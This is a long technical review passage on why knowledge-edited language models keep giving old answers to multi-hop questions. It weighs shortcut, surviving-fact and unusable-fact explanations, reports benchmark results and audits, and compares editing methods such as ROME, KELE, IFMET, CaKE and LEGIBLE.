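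Popularity also affected these results, but not always in the direction that Ju and colleagues' figures would suggest. One type of test covers logical consequences, such as that if Prince is someone's sibling, that person is also his. With ROME edits, GPT-J passed 53.8% of these tests for randomly chosen facts but only 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular entities are harder because editing one affects many more related facts. Popularity can evidently change how far an edit spreads even when the question isn't two-hop, which is another reason to control for it.

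### Faulty questions

Shaochen Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) checked the MQuAKE benchmark in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* and found that in 672 items of MQuAKE-CF-3K (22%), all three versions of the question leave out part of the intended chain.

One item is supposed to ask for the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three versions of the question ask for Mohler's own religion. An edit that gave Mohler a new employer might change the expected answer, even though the question doesn't depend on his employer. A model that repeated the old answer would be right, but Ju and colleagues' method would count that answer as a shortcut.

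This could matter a lot, because faulty items are about as common as stale answers. Not every faulty item will produce a stale answer, since the missing part of the chain may not be the part that the edit changes. It would be easy to check how many of the stale answers come from these 672 items, but the audit came out after Ju and colleagues' study and doesn't report the number.

The audit's best-known figures concern a different fault: items can contradict one another when a tester applies many edits together. For example, one item changes the maker of the Ford Mustang to Nintendo, and two others change it to Fiat. When a tester edits all 3,000 items together, 998 of them (33%) conflict with an edit from another item. No conflicts occur when the tester edits one item at a time, as Ju and colleagues seem to have done, so this fault probably didn't affect their rates.

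The audit also gives a figure of up to 76% corrupted data, which comes from MQuAKE-T, a separate part of the benchmark about real changes over time. The figure applies only if the tester makes 100 edits and also scores the unedited items. Most studies score only the edited items.

### Newer models and editors

Recent studies have tested newer models on the same questions, but they mostly report accuracy. *CaKE* tested several editing methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. After MEMIT edits, Llama 3 answered 76.3% of the single-hop questions correctly but only 11.5% of the multi-hop ones. The paper doesn't report how many of the wrong answers were the old ones.

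The paper's main example suggests that edited models may not usually give the old answer. The edit changes baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom, and the question asks for the capital of his country. According to the introduction, edited models still answer "Washington D.C.". But in the detailed analysis of this case, the model answered "Moscow" after one editor was applied and "Birmingham" after another, and after a third it replied that the answer was not known.

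Wu and colleagues report that ROME scored about 9% on Qwen2.5 7B, but again they don't say how many of the errors were the old answer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) usefully separates 240 questions that use the edited fact first from 359 that use it second, but its MQuAKE tests are still run on GPT-J.

Newer tests may also measure answers that a model gives after writing out its reasoning, rather than immediate answers. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (October 2026), a model wrote out its reasoning for 75% of multi-hop questions before editing and 81.3% afterwards. Ju and colleagues' prompts led the model to answer immediately, which gives shortcuts more chance to affect the answer. So a stale-answer rate from a model that writes out its steps would not show whether the rate for immediate answers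 has changed since GPT-J.

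## Are shortcuts the cause of the old answers?

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (November 2026), Zhiyun Shi taught Qwen2.5 7B that gelato comes from Portugal instead of Italy. When asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, the edited model still answered "Rome". There are three main explanations for an answer like this:

- The model has a direct link between gelato and Rome, which the edit didn't change.
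- The old fact survives somewhere in the model, so it still goes from gelato to Italy and from Italy to Rome.
- The model can state that gelato comes from Portugal but can't use Portugal to look up a capital.

An unusable new fact explains why the model doesn't answer "Lisbon", but not why it answers "Rome". To answer "Rome", the model must also have a direct link or a remnant of the old fact. So more than one explanation can apply to the same answer. The table shows what we'd expect if only one applied.

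| Test | Direct link | Surviving old fact | Unusable new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare subjects that often and rarely appear with the old answer | More old answers for frequent pairs | No difference | No difference |
| Erase what remains of "gelato comes from Italy" | Still "Rome" | Fewer old answers | Still not "Lisbon" |
| Insert "Portugal" where the second hop needs it | Still "Rome" | "Lisbon" | "Lisbon" |
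| Teach a fact about an invented subject | Two-hop questions work | Two-hop questions work | Two-hop questions fail |

### Erasing the suspected shortcuts

Ju and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts to see whether edited models then did better. They used the roughly 1,050 questions whose subject and old answer appear together more than 10 times in Wikipedia. For each question, they found the neurons that mattered most to the answer in all three wordings and set those neurons to zero. The table shows the percentage of cases with at least one old or right answer, before and after this erasure.

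| Model and editor | Stale, before | Stale, after | Right, before | Right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 25.8 | 25.4 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 18.8 | 17.5 | 13.7 | 15.8 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.9 | 22.1 | 12.5 | 14.1 |
| Llama 2, MEND | 31.1 | 21.5 | 25.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 2, ROME | 32.1 | 25.4 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 29.3 | 22.1 | 17.5 | 20.1 |

Stale answers fell in every row, but right answers rose much less. With MEMIT on Llama 2, about 76 fewer cases produced the stale answer and only about 28 more produced the right one. With MEND on Llama 2, stale answers fell the most, and right answers also fell. Over all six rows, the success rate rose by about a quarter as many points as the stale rate fell. If the erasure had removed a shortcut and left a working two-hop route, more of the stale answers should have been replaced by right ones.

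The bigger problem is how the neurons were chosen. The search scores each neuron by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer, which before the edit is the old answer. In the Twitter example, it picks out neurons that make "United States" more likely, whether through a direct link or through the intermediate fact that Jack Dorsey is American. Setting those neurons to zero therefore makes "United States" less likely whichever route the model uses.

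A case can also stop counting as stale without any improvement. If the erasure makes the model get a single-hop question wrong, the case counts as a failed edit instead. Ju and colleagues report only the stale and right answers after erasure, so it is unclear how many cases became failed edits.

In Llama 2, almost the whole drop came from cases where the model had given the old answer in all three wordings. With MEND, these fell from 17.8% to 5.5% of cases. They are the most likely shortcuts, but their drop is weaker evidence for the shortcut explanation than it seems. The method erased only neurons that mattered in all three wordings, so it would affect these cases most whatever their cause.

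A control erasure could have helped, but Ju and colleagues don't report one. They could have erased the same number of random neurons, or repeated the procedure on pairs that rarely appear together. They could also have erased neurons found through a question about a different American company. If that suppressed the old answer about Twitter just as well, the neurons would have more to do with the United States than with any link to Twitter.

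The experiment therefore shows that suppressing an old answer makes a model give it less often, but this is weak evidence that the answer came from a shortcut.

### Editing questions with a suspected shortcut

*CaKE* has a better test, which edits the first fact in questions Llama 3 8B could answer even without the first relation. The model gave the updated answer in about 65% of cases, so the two-hop route must have produced those answers. It may not have produced the model's answers to the same questions before the edit. The test used AlphaEdit, a later relative of ROME, which changes how the early layers process the subject's name, and this could weaken a direct link that starts from that name.

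*CaKE* doesn't say what the model answered in the other 35% of cases. Some answers may be old ones that came from a direct link. Others may come from failed edits, since Llama 3 correctly answered only 66.1% of MQuAKE's single-hop questions after AlphaEdit edits. The model may also have learned the new fact and then given some other wrong answer.

Shi's results suggest that much of the 35% is ordinary failure. Shi tested the same editor and model on MQuAKE questions where the edit changed the first fact but not the second. Among questions the unedited model had answered correctly, the edited model gave the updated answer 60% of the time. The edited model therefore did no worse on the suspected shortcut questions than on questions in general, although the two studies used different questions and scoring, and *CaKE* doesn't report how many questions it tested.

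The selection method is also imprecise. A model given only "capital" and "Eiffel Tower" may infer that the missing relation is the tower's country and then combine the facts as usual. *CaKE* suggests that this sometimes happens. The selected questions probably include both real shortcuts and cases like this, so the 65% doesn't measure how often an edit overcomes a real shortcut.

A direct association with the subject can override an answer the model has already reached, though the evidence here is only one example. When asked for the country of the person who created *Hamlet*, an unedited model in *CaKE* answered "Denmark", where the play is set. "England" had been the leading answer inside the network around layer 27 before "Denmark" overtook it.

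Another result in the paper is hard to explain with shortcuts. ROME changes an early layer, while an editor called WISE acts on a late one. The table shows each editor's accuracy on two-hop questions, broken down by which fact the edit changed.

| Model and editor | First fact edited | Second fact edited |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 16.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, WISE | 49.9% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 10.6% | 8.3% |
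| Qwen2.5 7B, WISE | 8.3% | 33.6% |

ROME did better when the edit changed the first fact, and WISE did better when it changed the second. A direct link between the subject and the old answer exists before either editor is used, so it can't explain this reversal. A difference in which layers are edited can explain it. If the model handles the first hop in early layers and the second in later ones, an edit to one set of layers can miss the hop handled in the other, and the model then uses the old fact.

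### Remnants of the old fact

Editing a fact often doesn't remove the old one. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls it superficial editing when an edited model scores almost perfectly on the usual tests but can still produce the old fact in other contexts.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *KELE*, argue that these remnants cause stale two-hop answers. They measure what is left of an old fact with a retain score:

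RS = (Dₒ − μ) / σ

Dₒ is the score that the edited model gives to the old object when it is asked the single-hop question. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores for all possible next tokens. A retain score of 10 means that "Italy" scores 10 standard deviations above the average token when the model completes "Gelato was created in the country of". Most facts in unedited GPT-J had retain scores between about 10 and 15. ROME lowered the retain scores, but many stayed between 5 and 10.

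When the retain score was higher, GPT-J gave the old two-hop answer more often and the right one less often. Ju and colleagues found that old and right answers both became more common as co-occurrence counts rose, which fame could explain. Fame can't easily explain why right answers become rarer as the retain score rises, so the retain score result is more informative.

The number of edits might explain part of it. Zhang and colleagues add up the retain scores of all the facts an item changes, so items with more edits tend to have higher totals. These items may also be harder to answer correctly because the model has to use more new facts.

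KELE, the editing method that gives the paper its name, tries to remove the remnants. It adds a penalty to ROME's usual objective:

Lₑ = max(0, Dₒ − D₍ₖ₎)

Here D₍ₖ₎ is the score of the k-th most likely token. The penalty pushes the old object down the ranking until it is no longer above that token, then stops, which limits damage to other facts. These are the percentages of old and right answers with worked examples in the prompt but no written reasoning:

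| Model | Old answer, ROME | Old answer, KELE | Right answer, ROME | Right answer, KELE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 13.6 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.1 | 28.1 | 15.9 | 18.1 |

The improvements are small and depend on the settings. In their 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues edited a different layer of GPT-J and reported that 15.4% of its answers were right in the same test. As they strengthened the penalty, the share of old answers kept falling, but the share of right answers soon stopped rising. Similarly, when erasing neurons in Llama 2 suppressed the old answer, the model often still didn't give the new one.

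The test would have been clearer if Zhang and colleagues had separated the items by which fact was edited. If the edit changes the first fact, the penalty suppresses "Italy", and a direct link from gelato to Rome should survive. But in most MQuAKE items, an edit changes the final answer, so the penalty suppresses the old final answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can also weaken the old object's associations with other subjects.

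A direct link between subject and answer should matter much less when the model writes out each step, but most of the old answers remained even then. Before editing, GPT-J gave the original answer to 22.0% of questions when it answered immediately and to 55.5% when it wrote out its reasoning. After ROME edits, it did so for 13.6% and 28.7%, so about 62% of the old answers remained without written steps and 52% with them. For Llama 2, the shares were 80% and 76%.

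These figures include edits that failed outright, and a model can write the correct steps and still give the old answer. Even so, the figures suggest that old answers often persist because the model still recalls the old fact, not because it skips a hop.

One of the paper's examples may involve both a direct link and an old fact. An edit gave the film-maker Satyajit Ray a new child, Kisshomaru Ueshiba, who is Japanese. Zhang and colleagues then asked which country the child of the creator of Feluda, Ray's fictional detective, is a citizen of. After a ROME edit, GPT-J answered "India" and added that the Feluda saga was a tale of India, which suggests a direct link between Feluda and India. After a KELE edit, it answered "Japan". The penalty applied to Ray's old child and not to Feluda, so any direct link was probably still there, but it wasn't strong enough to decide the answer without the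 old fact.

Co-occurrence can also make an ordinary single fact harder to replace. Gottesman and colleagues put false facts in a prompt, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and checked whether their model accepted them. The model accepted them most often when the subject and the original answer were weakly associated in its training text. After about one pass through the training data, it became resistant to changing strongly associated facts.

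A subject that often appears with the old final answer probably often appears with the old bridge entity too. For example, text about gelato that mentions Rome is likely to mention Italy. The first fact, that gelato comes from Italy, may then be harder to edit, even if the model has no direct link between gelato and Rome. This could be another reason why frequent pairs produce more stale answers.

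### Learning a fact in the wrong form

Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches a model to output a new fact but not to use it. The main test has 213 two-hop questions from MQuAKE, each combining an edited first fact with an unedited second one. Shi fine-tuned three models on one edit at a time, using a sentence that states the new fact and six rewordings of it.

After editing, the models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts, and they already knew 86% to 91% of the second facts. But they answered only 30% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% of the original versions before editing.

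To see why, Shi looked at the model's internal state at the end of the phrase describing the bridge entity, such as "the country where gelato originated". The second hop depends on this state representing Portugal. Shi compared it with the original model's state after the name in the neutral sentence "This is about Portugal".

The comparison only matters in layers where the second hop still uses the bridge entity. To find them, Shi blocked later parts of the prompt from receiving information from that position. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, blocking from layer 22 onwards preserved 86% of the right answers, and blocking from layer 24 onwards preserved 99%. So the second hop had mostly finished using the bridge entity by layer 24.

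At that layer, fine-tuning had hardly moved the state towards the new entity. On a scale where 0 means the two states are identical, the typical distance was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after it. Before the edit, the state resembled the new entity more than the old one for 23% of the questions. Afterwards, it did so for about 38%. The measure is noisy, since the model had no reason to represent the new entity in that first 23%. Still, in most cases the edited model could state the new fact, such as that gelato came from Portugal, while the state used by the second hop looked more like the old entity, Italy.

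This combines two of the explanations. The old fact remains in the form the second hop uses, and the new fact exists mainly in a form the model can output. A single-hop test would not detect the problem because it checks only the output.

Shi then replaced the state at the bridge position with the original model's state for the new entity and changed nothing else. Accuracy in Qwen2.5 rose from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to 54% or 55%. It reached 35–45% in Llama 3 8B and 45–51% in Qwen3 8B. Accuracy never exceeded 20% when Shi inserted the old entity or an unrelated one, so the improvement depended on inserting the new entity.

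The edited models could therefore often perform the second hop once they had the right bridge entity. This is strong evidence that something was wrong with the bridge, but it doesn't quite rule out a direct link. A phrase like "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" ends with the subject's name, so replacing the state at that position could also remove the information that a direct link would use. Questions with other words after the name, as in "the country where gelato originated", would be a cleaner test.

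Unedited models also provide evidence, since any direct links they have are intact. With the same replacement of the bridge entity, Qwen2.5 gave the new answer 68% of the time, Llama 3 57% and Qwen3 58%, all higher than the 43% to 51% they scored on the original questions in the same format. If direct links had controlled most of the answers, changing the bridge entity should have had much less effect.

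The wrong answers also suggest that shortcuts are not the cause. Models edited by ordinary fine-tuning or CaKE gave the new bridge entity itself as the answer in 25% to 56% of their errors. For example, one edit changed the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya's citizenship to Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 answered "Latvia". Neither a direct link to the old answer nor a surviving old fact would produce this kind of error.

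But some of Shi's examples are ambiguous. Gelato and Rome probably appear together in plenty of text, so the answer "Rome" could come from a direct link between the two. In another example, an edit changed the creator of Hannibal Lecter to the Finnish comedian Spede Pasanen, and the model gave "Italy" as the creator's country. Shi attributes this to the old bridge entity. However, Lecter's real creator, Thomas Harris, is American, so an association between the name "Hannibal" and Italy seems more likely. Shi did not count how often subjects and old answers appear together, which might have revealed more cases like this.

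*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* also explains two-hop failures without appealing to shortcuts. It attributes ROME's failures to bridge entities that appear too late in the network, edits that generalise poorly, and overfitting to the new fact.

### Teaching the fact in a usable form

If this diagnosis is right, moving the bridge state towards the new entity during training should fix many two-hop answers. Shi tested this with a method called LEGIBLE, which adds two terms to the usual training loss:

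L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the words of the new fact. In L_read, h is the edited model's state at the end of a phrase such as "gelato's country of origin", and e is the original model's state after "Portugal" in the neutral sentence. The loss is smallest when the two match. L_keep applies the same loss to three other subjects with the same relation, but with their original values as the targets, so that the edit doesn't also change other foods' country of origin to Portugal. The weight w was 3 in the main experiments.

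LEGIBLE uses no two-hop questions in training and never mentions the old final answer. The table shows the results on the 213 questions.

| Model | Unedited, original questions | Fine-tuning | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 38% | 78% |

With LEGIBLE, the models used new facts in two-hop questions more often than they had used their original knowledge. In Qwen2.5 7B, the distance between the bridge state and the new entity fell from 0.79 to 0.16. Accuracy also rose with the weight of the added terms, from 30% without them to 51% at a weight of 0.1 and 66% at a weight of 1.

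Extra training at the right position was not enough to produce the gain; the form of the target also mattered. When Shi pulled the bridge towards the direction that makes a model output the new entity's name, accuracy was only 22% to 23% across the three smaller models. Pulling it towards an unrelated entity gave 15% to 23%.

LEGIBLE also worked with unfamiliar wording. About three quarters of the questions used a description of the bridge entity that had not appeared in training, and Qwen2.5 got 69% of these right.

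However, the scoring is generous because it counts an answer as right if the correct name appears anywhere in the first ten tokens, in either of two formats, even if the model names the bridge entity first. A stricter score rejects any answer that mentions the bridge entity or the old answer. By that standard, Qwen2.5 scored 50% with LEGIBLE, 15% with fine-tuning and 35% on the original questions. The improvement is still large, but the 71% does not measure the rate of latent composition.

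Two further experiments show that a model can fail without a shortcut or a conflicting old fact. The first used 1,380 questions from the half-invented test by Balesni and colleagues, in which a made-up person is connected to a real place or thing, so the questions have no old answer. Fine-tuned Llama 3 answered 17% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity. LEGIBLE raised two-hop accuracy to 49%.

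In the second experiment, Shi retrained Qwen2.5 on true facts it already knew, then asked it two-hop questions whose second relations had not appeared in training. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 75% to 57%, while LEGIBLE raised it to 89%. Any direct link between the subject and the old answer would have helped, because the old answer was still right, so something else must have caused the drop. Damage to the bridge entity's representation is a good candidate.

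To check for guessing in this experiment, Shi swapped in a subject that should lead to a different answer. The unedited model still gave the original answer for 7.9% of the questions. Those answers may have come from relation-answer shortcuts, but leaving out these questions barely changed the results.

### How much room does this leave for shortcuts?

Questions that a model answered correctly before the edit are the most useful for estimating how often direct links cause old answers, since a model can't return to an answer it never gave. On these questions, LEGIBLE produced the updated answer 81% of the time in Qwen2.5 7B, 68% in Llama 3 and 78% in Qwen3. Direct links can therefore have decided at most 19% to 32% of the answers after LEGIBLE edits, depending on the model. The true share is probably much lower, because the errors also include missing second facts and other mistakes.

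After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave the updated answer to only 35% to 37% of the same questions. LEGIBLE fixed a net 50% to 70% of those failures without targeting any link to the old answer. Most two-hop failures after fine-tuning therefore seem to come from how the model learns the new fact.

Shortcuts could still contribute to more stale answers than these figures suggest. If the new bridge entity is only weakly represented, a direct link may be enough to tip the model towards the old answer, even though the same link would not be enough against a stronger bridge. LEGIBLE might also weaken direct links by changing the state at the subject's name. The 19% to 32% limit therefore applies to the effect of shortcuts after a good edit, and their effect may be larger after a poor one.

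Shortcuts are probably not the main reason edited models fail to give the new answer, but they probably do sometimes determine which wrong answer appears instead. The model can't use Portugal properly, so the answer comes by another route, which may be the surviving fact about Italy, a direct link to Rome, or both. Nobody has measured how often each is responsible. Shortcuts could also be responsible more often in GPT-J and Llama 2, the models that Ju and colleagues tested, because Shi's results come from newer models.

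### An experiment to separate the causes

A better experiment would use two questions about the same edit. Suppose an edit changes a singer's citizenship from France to Japan. One question is about the capital of the singer's country, and the other is about its national anthem. Suppose also that the singer's name often appears with "Paris" in the training text but never with "La Marseillaise".

Both questions depend on the same subject, the same new fact and whatever remains of the old one. If the model gives the old answer more often for the capital than for the anthem, neither the singer's fame nor a failed edit can explain the difference. Some second facts are easier to recall than others, so the experiment should also include subjects with the opposite pattern, such as a footballer whose name often appears with the anthem and rarely with the capital.

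The procedure could be:

1. Choose an OLMo model, so that researchers can search its actual training text, and count how often each subject appears with the old bridge entity and each old answer.
2. Keep only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit, and check that it knows the second fact about the new bridge entity.
3. Edit the first fact, confirm that the model can state it in several wordings, and compare the rates of old answers for frequent and rare pairs.
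4. Insert the original model's state for the new bridge entity, using questions in which the description doesn't end with the subject's name.

If shortcuts cause the old answers, the model should give them more often for frequent subject-answer pairs, and many should remain after the new bridge entity is inserted. If they come from an old fact the model still retains, they should appear at similar rates for the two questions, and inserting the new entity should correct both. If the model can't use the new fact, inserting the entity should also correct both, but before the insertion the model should often give the new bridge entity or an unrelated answer instead of the old one.

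Adding text to the training data would test the cause more directly. Researchers could train two copies of the model, giving one extra passages that mention the singer and "La Marseillaise" together without mentioning France or the singer's citizenship, and then make the same edit to both. If only the copy with the extra passages kept answering "La Marseillaise", a direct link between the singer and the song would be the best explanation.

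## What makes an edited fact reach the two-hop answer?

An editing method can remove the direct link between a subject and an old answer, make the new answer stronger than the old one, or split the question into steps that don't trigger the link. Ju and colleagues tried the first approach by erasing neurons. Most other methods take the second, by changing the model's weights, or the third, by leaving the stored facts alone and having the model write out its steps.

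### Writing the fact where the second hop looks

Editors like ROME write a new fact into a model's early layers, often too early for the second hop to use it. Zhang and colleagues, who designed IFMET, applied the logit lens to the last position of two-hop prompts in GPT-J. Signs of the bridge entity peaked in layers 15 to 17, and signs of the final answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the bridge entity in layers 17 to 19 made the right answer less likely, while suppressing an unrelated word had no clear effect. The second hop seems to happen well after layers 3 to 8, where the editor PMET writes its facts.

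IFMET writes each fact twice. Suppose an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford:

1. Take the prompt "The capital city of Spain is" and search for an internal state at "Spain" that makes the model answer "Hartford".
2. Change the weights in layers 3 to 8 so that they produce this state.
3. Find a fact that leads to Spain, such as that Barcelona is in Spain, and check that the model knows it.
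4. Combine the two facts in a new prompt, "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", and search for a state at its last word that makes the model answer "Hartford".
5. Change the weights in layers 16 to 20 so that they produce that state.

If this works, the model should also answer "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country, although neither prompt mentioned Picasso. Both weight changes solve the same problem:

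minimise λ‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

W is a layer's old weight matrix and Ŵ is the new one. K₀ holds inputs for facts that should stay the same, K₁ holds the inputs for the new fact, and V₁ holds the outputs that produce the new answer. A larger λ protects the other facts more strongly.

The table compares IFMET with PMET on GPT-J, which answered immediately. The values are percentages of MQuAKE items, and "start" includes items that change every fact.

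| Position of the edit | Right, PMET | Right, IFMET | Old answer, PMET | Old answer, IFMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.1 | 20.2 | 23.6 | 20.2 |
| Middle | 16.1 | 15.3 | 35.7 | 34.3 |
| End | 6.5 | 33.4 | 41.9 | 24.3 |

For edits at the end of the chain, IFMET reduced the share of old answers by 18 percentage points and raised the share of right answers by 27. This is much better than neuron erasure, which mostly replaced old answers with other wrong ones. But IFMET only makes "Hartford" a stronger competitor and leaves any link between Picasso and Madrid unchanged, and 24% of the answers were still the old ones.

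Some of the gain may come from a new shortcut. Step 4 trains the model to output "Hartford" after a phrase like "the capital city of the country where", and the model might learn to do this even when the country isn't Spain. On a smaller set of items, 79% of neighbouring facts stayed intact after an edit with PMET, compared with 70% with IFMET. A simple check would be to ask the edited model for the capital of the country where Lyon is located.

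Redundant Editing is a cruder version of the same idea. It runs ROME separately on several layers and loads all the changed layers into one model. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* reports that editing six layers of GPT-J instead of one raised average accuracy on two-hop questions from 16.1% to 31.6%.

That average combines two opposite results. The method raised accuracy from 3.9% to 39.8% when the edit changed the second fact, but lowered it from 28.3% to 23.3% when the edit changed the first fact, and with it the bridge entity.

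The edited model also seems to repeat the new object too readily. For example, an edit might move the Burj Khalifa to Spain, making Spain the country with the world's tallest building. After edits like this in six layers, the model correctly answered the unchanged first-hop question (which building is the tallest?) only 50% of the time, compared with 75% after an edit in one layer. In a separate test, the share of neighbouring facts it kept fell from 76% to 17%. Some correct two-hop answers may therefore occur because the model outputs "Spain" whenever the topic is close enough.

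The same tendency lowers accuracy when the edit changes the first fact, because the new object is then the bridge entity rather than the answer. With six edited layers, removing the bridge entity from the candidate answers raised the number of correct answers from 23 to 52. The old object also remained among the model's ten most likely answers in 46% of cases, so these edits override old knowledge without removing it.

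*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) chooses which layers to edit by looking at individual neurons. It distinguishes "query" neurons, which carry information about the bridge entity, from "value" neurons, which push the model towards an answer. Disabling the 100 strongest query neurons in one layer of GPT-J cut its performance on two-hop questions by 46%, and in another layer by 62%. The number of active value neurons in nearby layers fell from 77 to 17. ACE therefore edits the deep layers that hold the value neurons, then the middle layers whose query neurons activate them.

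ACE scored 58.2% on Qwen3 8B and 46.5% on GPT-J, using MQuAKE questions that the unedited models could answer. The paper's main reported gains, 37 and 9 percentage points, are over PMET, which wasn't always the strongest alternative. ROME scored 28.8% on Qwen3, so the gain over the best alternative there was 29 points. On GPT-J items with only one edit, ACE scored 45.3%, below MEMIT's 64.3%. The prompts also included examples of written reasoning, so these scores don't cleanly measure latent composition.

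### Why edits to the last fact are easier

IFMET and Redundant Editing both gained most when the edited fact was the last hop, probably because the model then only has to output the new object, without using it to look up another fact.

*PropMEND* (2025) shows how large this difference can be on RippleEdits. When the answer appeared in the text of an edit, continued training on that text raised accuracy from 11.6% to 76.0%. When it did not, the unedited model scored 9.2% and the best existing editor scored 12.7%. PropMEND, which trains a second network to produce weight changes that carry over to related questions, reached 22.4%. These low scores are partly due to missing knowledge. A model that never learned who Keir Starmer's siblings are can't name the new British prime minister's siblings, even after a perfect edit.

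### Practising with the new fact

CaKE trains a model on questions that require it to use the new fact. The method is based on an analysis of how Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B answer two-hop questions. When a model answers correctly, it identifies the bridge entity while processing the words that describe it, passes the entity to the last position in the prompt, and retrieves the answer there in later layers.

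To test this account, the researchers replaced the bridge entity at the last position. For example, in a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced France with China and checked whether the answer became "renminbi". These replacements worked 85% of the time in Llama 3 and 97% in Qwen2.5.

They then looked at what goes wrong when a model knows both facts but misses the two-hop question. Llama 3 showed two patterns:

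- **The bridge entity doesn't arrive.** For some bridge entities, the model failed every two-hop question the researchers tried. They found the bridge entity at the last position in only 18% of these cases, compared with 68% when the answer was right. When it did appear, it was typically around layer 21 instead of layer 13, which fits the explanation in *Hopping Too Late*.
- **The bridge entity arrives but has too little effect.** In other cases, the model failed one question but could answer others with the same bridge entity and second fact. The bridge entity was present at the last position 60% of the time, but the right answer appeared there only 23% of the time.

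Copying the bridge entity to the last position usually worked better for the first problem, while back-patching, which has the model process an existing state again, worked better for the second.

*CaKE* addresses both problems with two kinds of practice question. Suppose an edit makes someone a citizen of Japan. In the first kind, this person wears green, two others wear red and blue, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. It has to work out who is meant before it can recall the new fact, so the fact acts as the second hop. In the second kind, a book discusses Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must give the page that covers this person's country. Here the new fact is the first hop, and the model has to use "Japan" to find the page.

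A separate language model writes these questions, which costs about $20 for the whole dataset. CaKE then fine-tunes small additions to every layer of the edited model. The table gives accuracy on MQuAKE-CF-3K.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 17.6% | 10.7% |
| IFMET (reimplemented) | 23.2% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning on plain statements of the fact | 27.6% | 24.9% |
| CaKE | 57.3% | 61.4% |

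Fine-tuning on plain statements did much better in the larger Llama 3 70B, where it scored 53.2%, compared with 65.4% for CaKE. Unlike Redundant Editing, CaKE did little damage elsewhere. After CaKE's edits, Llama 3 8B scored within about one percentage point of the unedited model on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* later found that CaKE's gains lie mostly in questions whose answer was in its training text. On questions where the edit changed only the bridge entity, each of the three models tested answered about 30% correctly after CaKE, no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. The state that the second hop reads was also still as far from the new entity as before the edit.

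The two results are compatible, because 62% of MQuAKE-CF-3K items have the final answer in an edited fact. If CaKE gets 30% of the remaining items right, it needs about 74% on the items with an exposed answer to reach 57.3% overall. (This is only a rough reconstruction, since the later study used a smaller set of two-hop questions.)

Training on the book question gives the model little practice at recalling facts about the new bridge entity, because the page numbers are in the prompt and the model only has to match "Japan" with a word it has just read. Recalling Japan's capital is harder, as Greenblatt's tests with and without supplied facts showed. LEGIBLE, which trains the bridge state directly, did much better on questions that require this recall.

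CaKE has no step to remove a direct link. Its training changes every layer and might weaken such a link by accident, but it seems mainly to strengthen the new answer.

### Leaving the weights alone

Other methods keep the new facts in a separate store. MeLLo, introduced with the MQuAKE benchmark, prompts the model to break a question into subquestions. The model gives a tentative answer to each one, and the system retrieves the most relevant edit from the store. If the edit contradicts the tentative answer, the model adopts the edit before going to the next subquestion.

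Splitting the question into subquestions avoids a direct link between the subject and the final answer, because the last subquestion names the bridge entity instead of the subject. A model that links Twitter with the United States can still answer correctly when it is given the edited fact and asked where Jack Dorsey holds citizenship.

The results depend heavily on how well the model follows the procedure. *CaKE* reports that MeLLo scored 16% on Llama 3 8B and 6% on Llama 3 70B, and that the models struggled to keep to the required format. With the stronger DeepSeek-V3, Wu and colleagues measured 81% on two-hop questions but 9% on four-hop questions.

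Successors to MeLLo make the procedure more reliable. PokeMQA uses a separate classifier to decide whether an edit applies, and DeepEdit constrains what the model can write at each step. In *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with their own, IRAKE. They used Llama 3 8B, a version of MQuAKE without contradictory edits, and a store containing every edit in the test.

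| Method | Right answer | Right chain of steps |
|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 14.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepEdit | 17.8% | 9.5% |
| PokeMQA | 36.8% | 25.0% |
| IRAKE | 55.2% | 44.8% |

Every method reached some right answers through an unexpected chain. Such a chain can be legitimate, but it can also mean that the model found the answer in a retrieved edit without working through the question.

Reason-KE avoids repeated retrieval by putting the edits in the prompt and training the model to write a single chain of reasoning. The chain has four stages: acknowledge the new facts, judge which are relevant, apply or ignore each one, and work out the answer. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on chains written by DeepSeek-R1. The model averaged 90.2% on MQuAKE-CF-3K across prompts with and without irrelevant edits.

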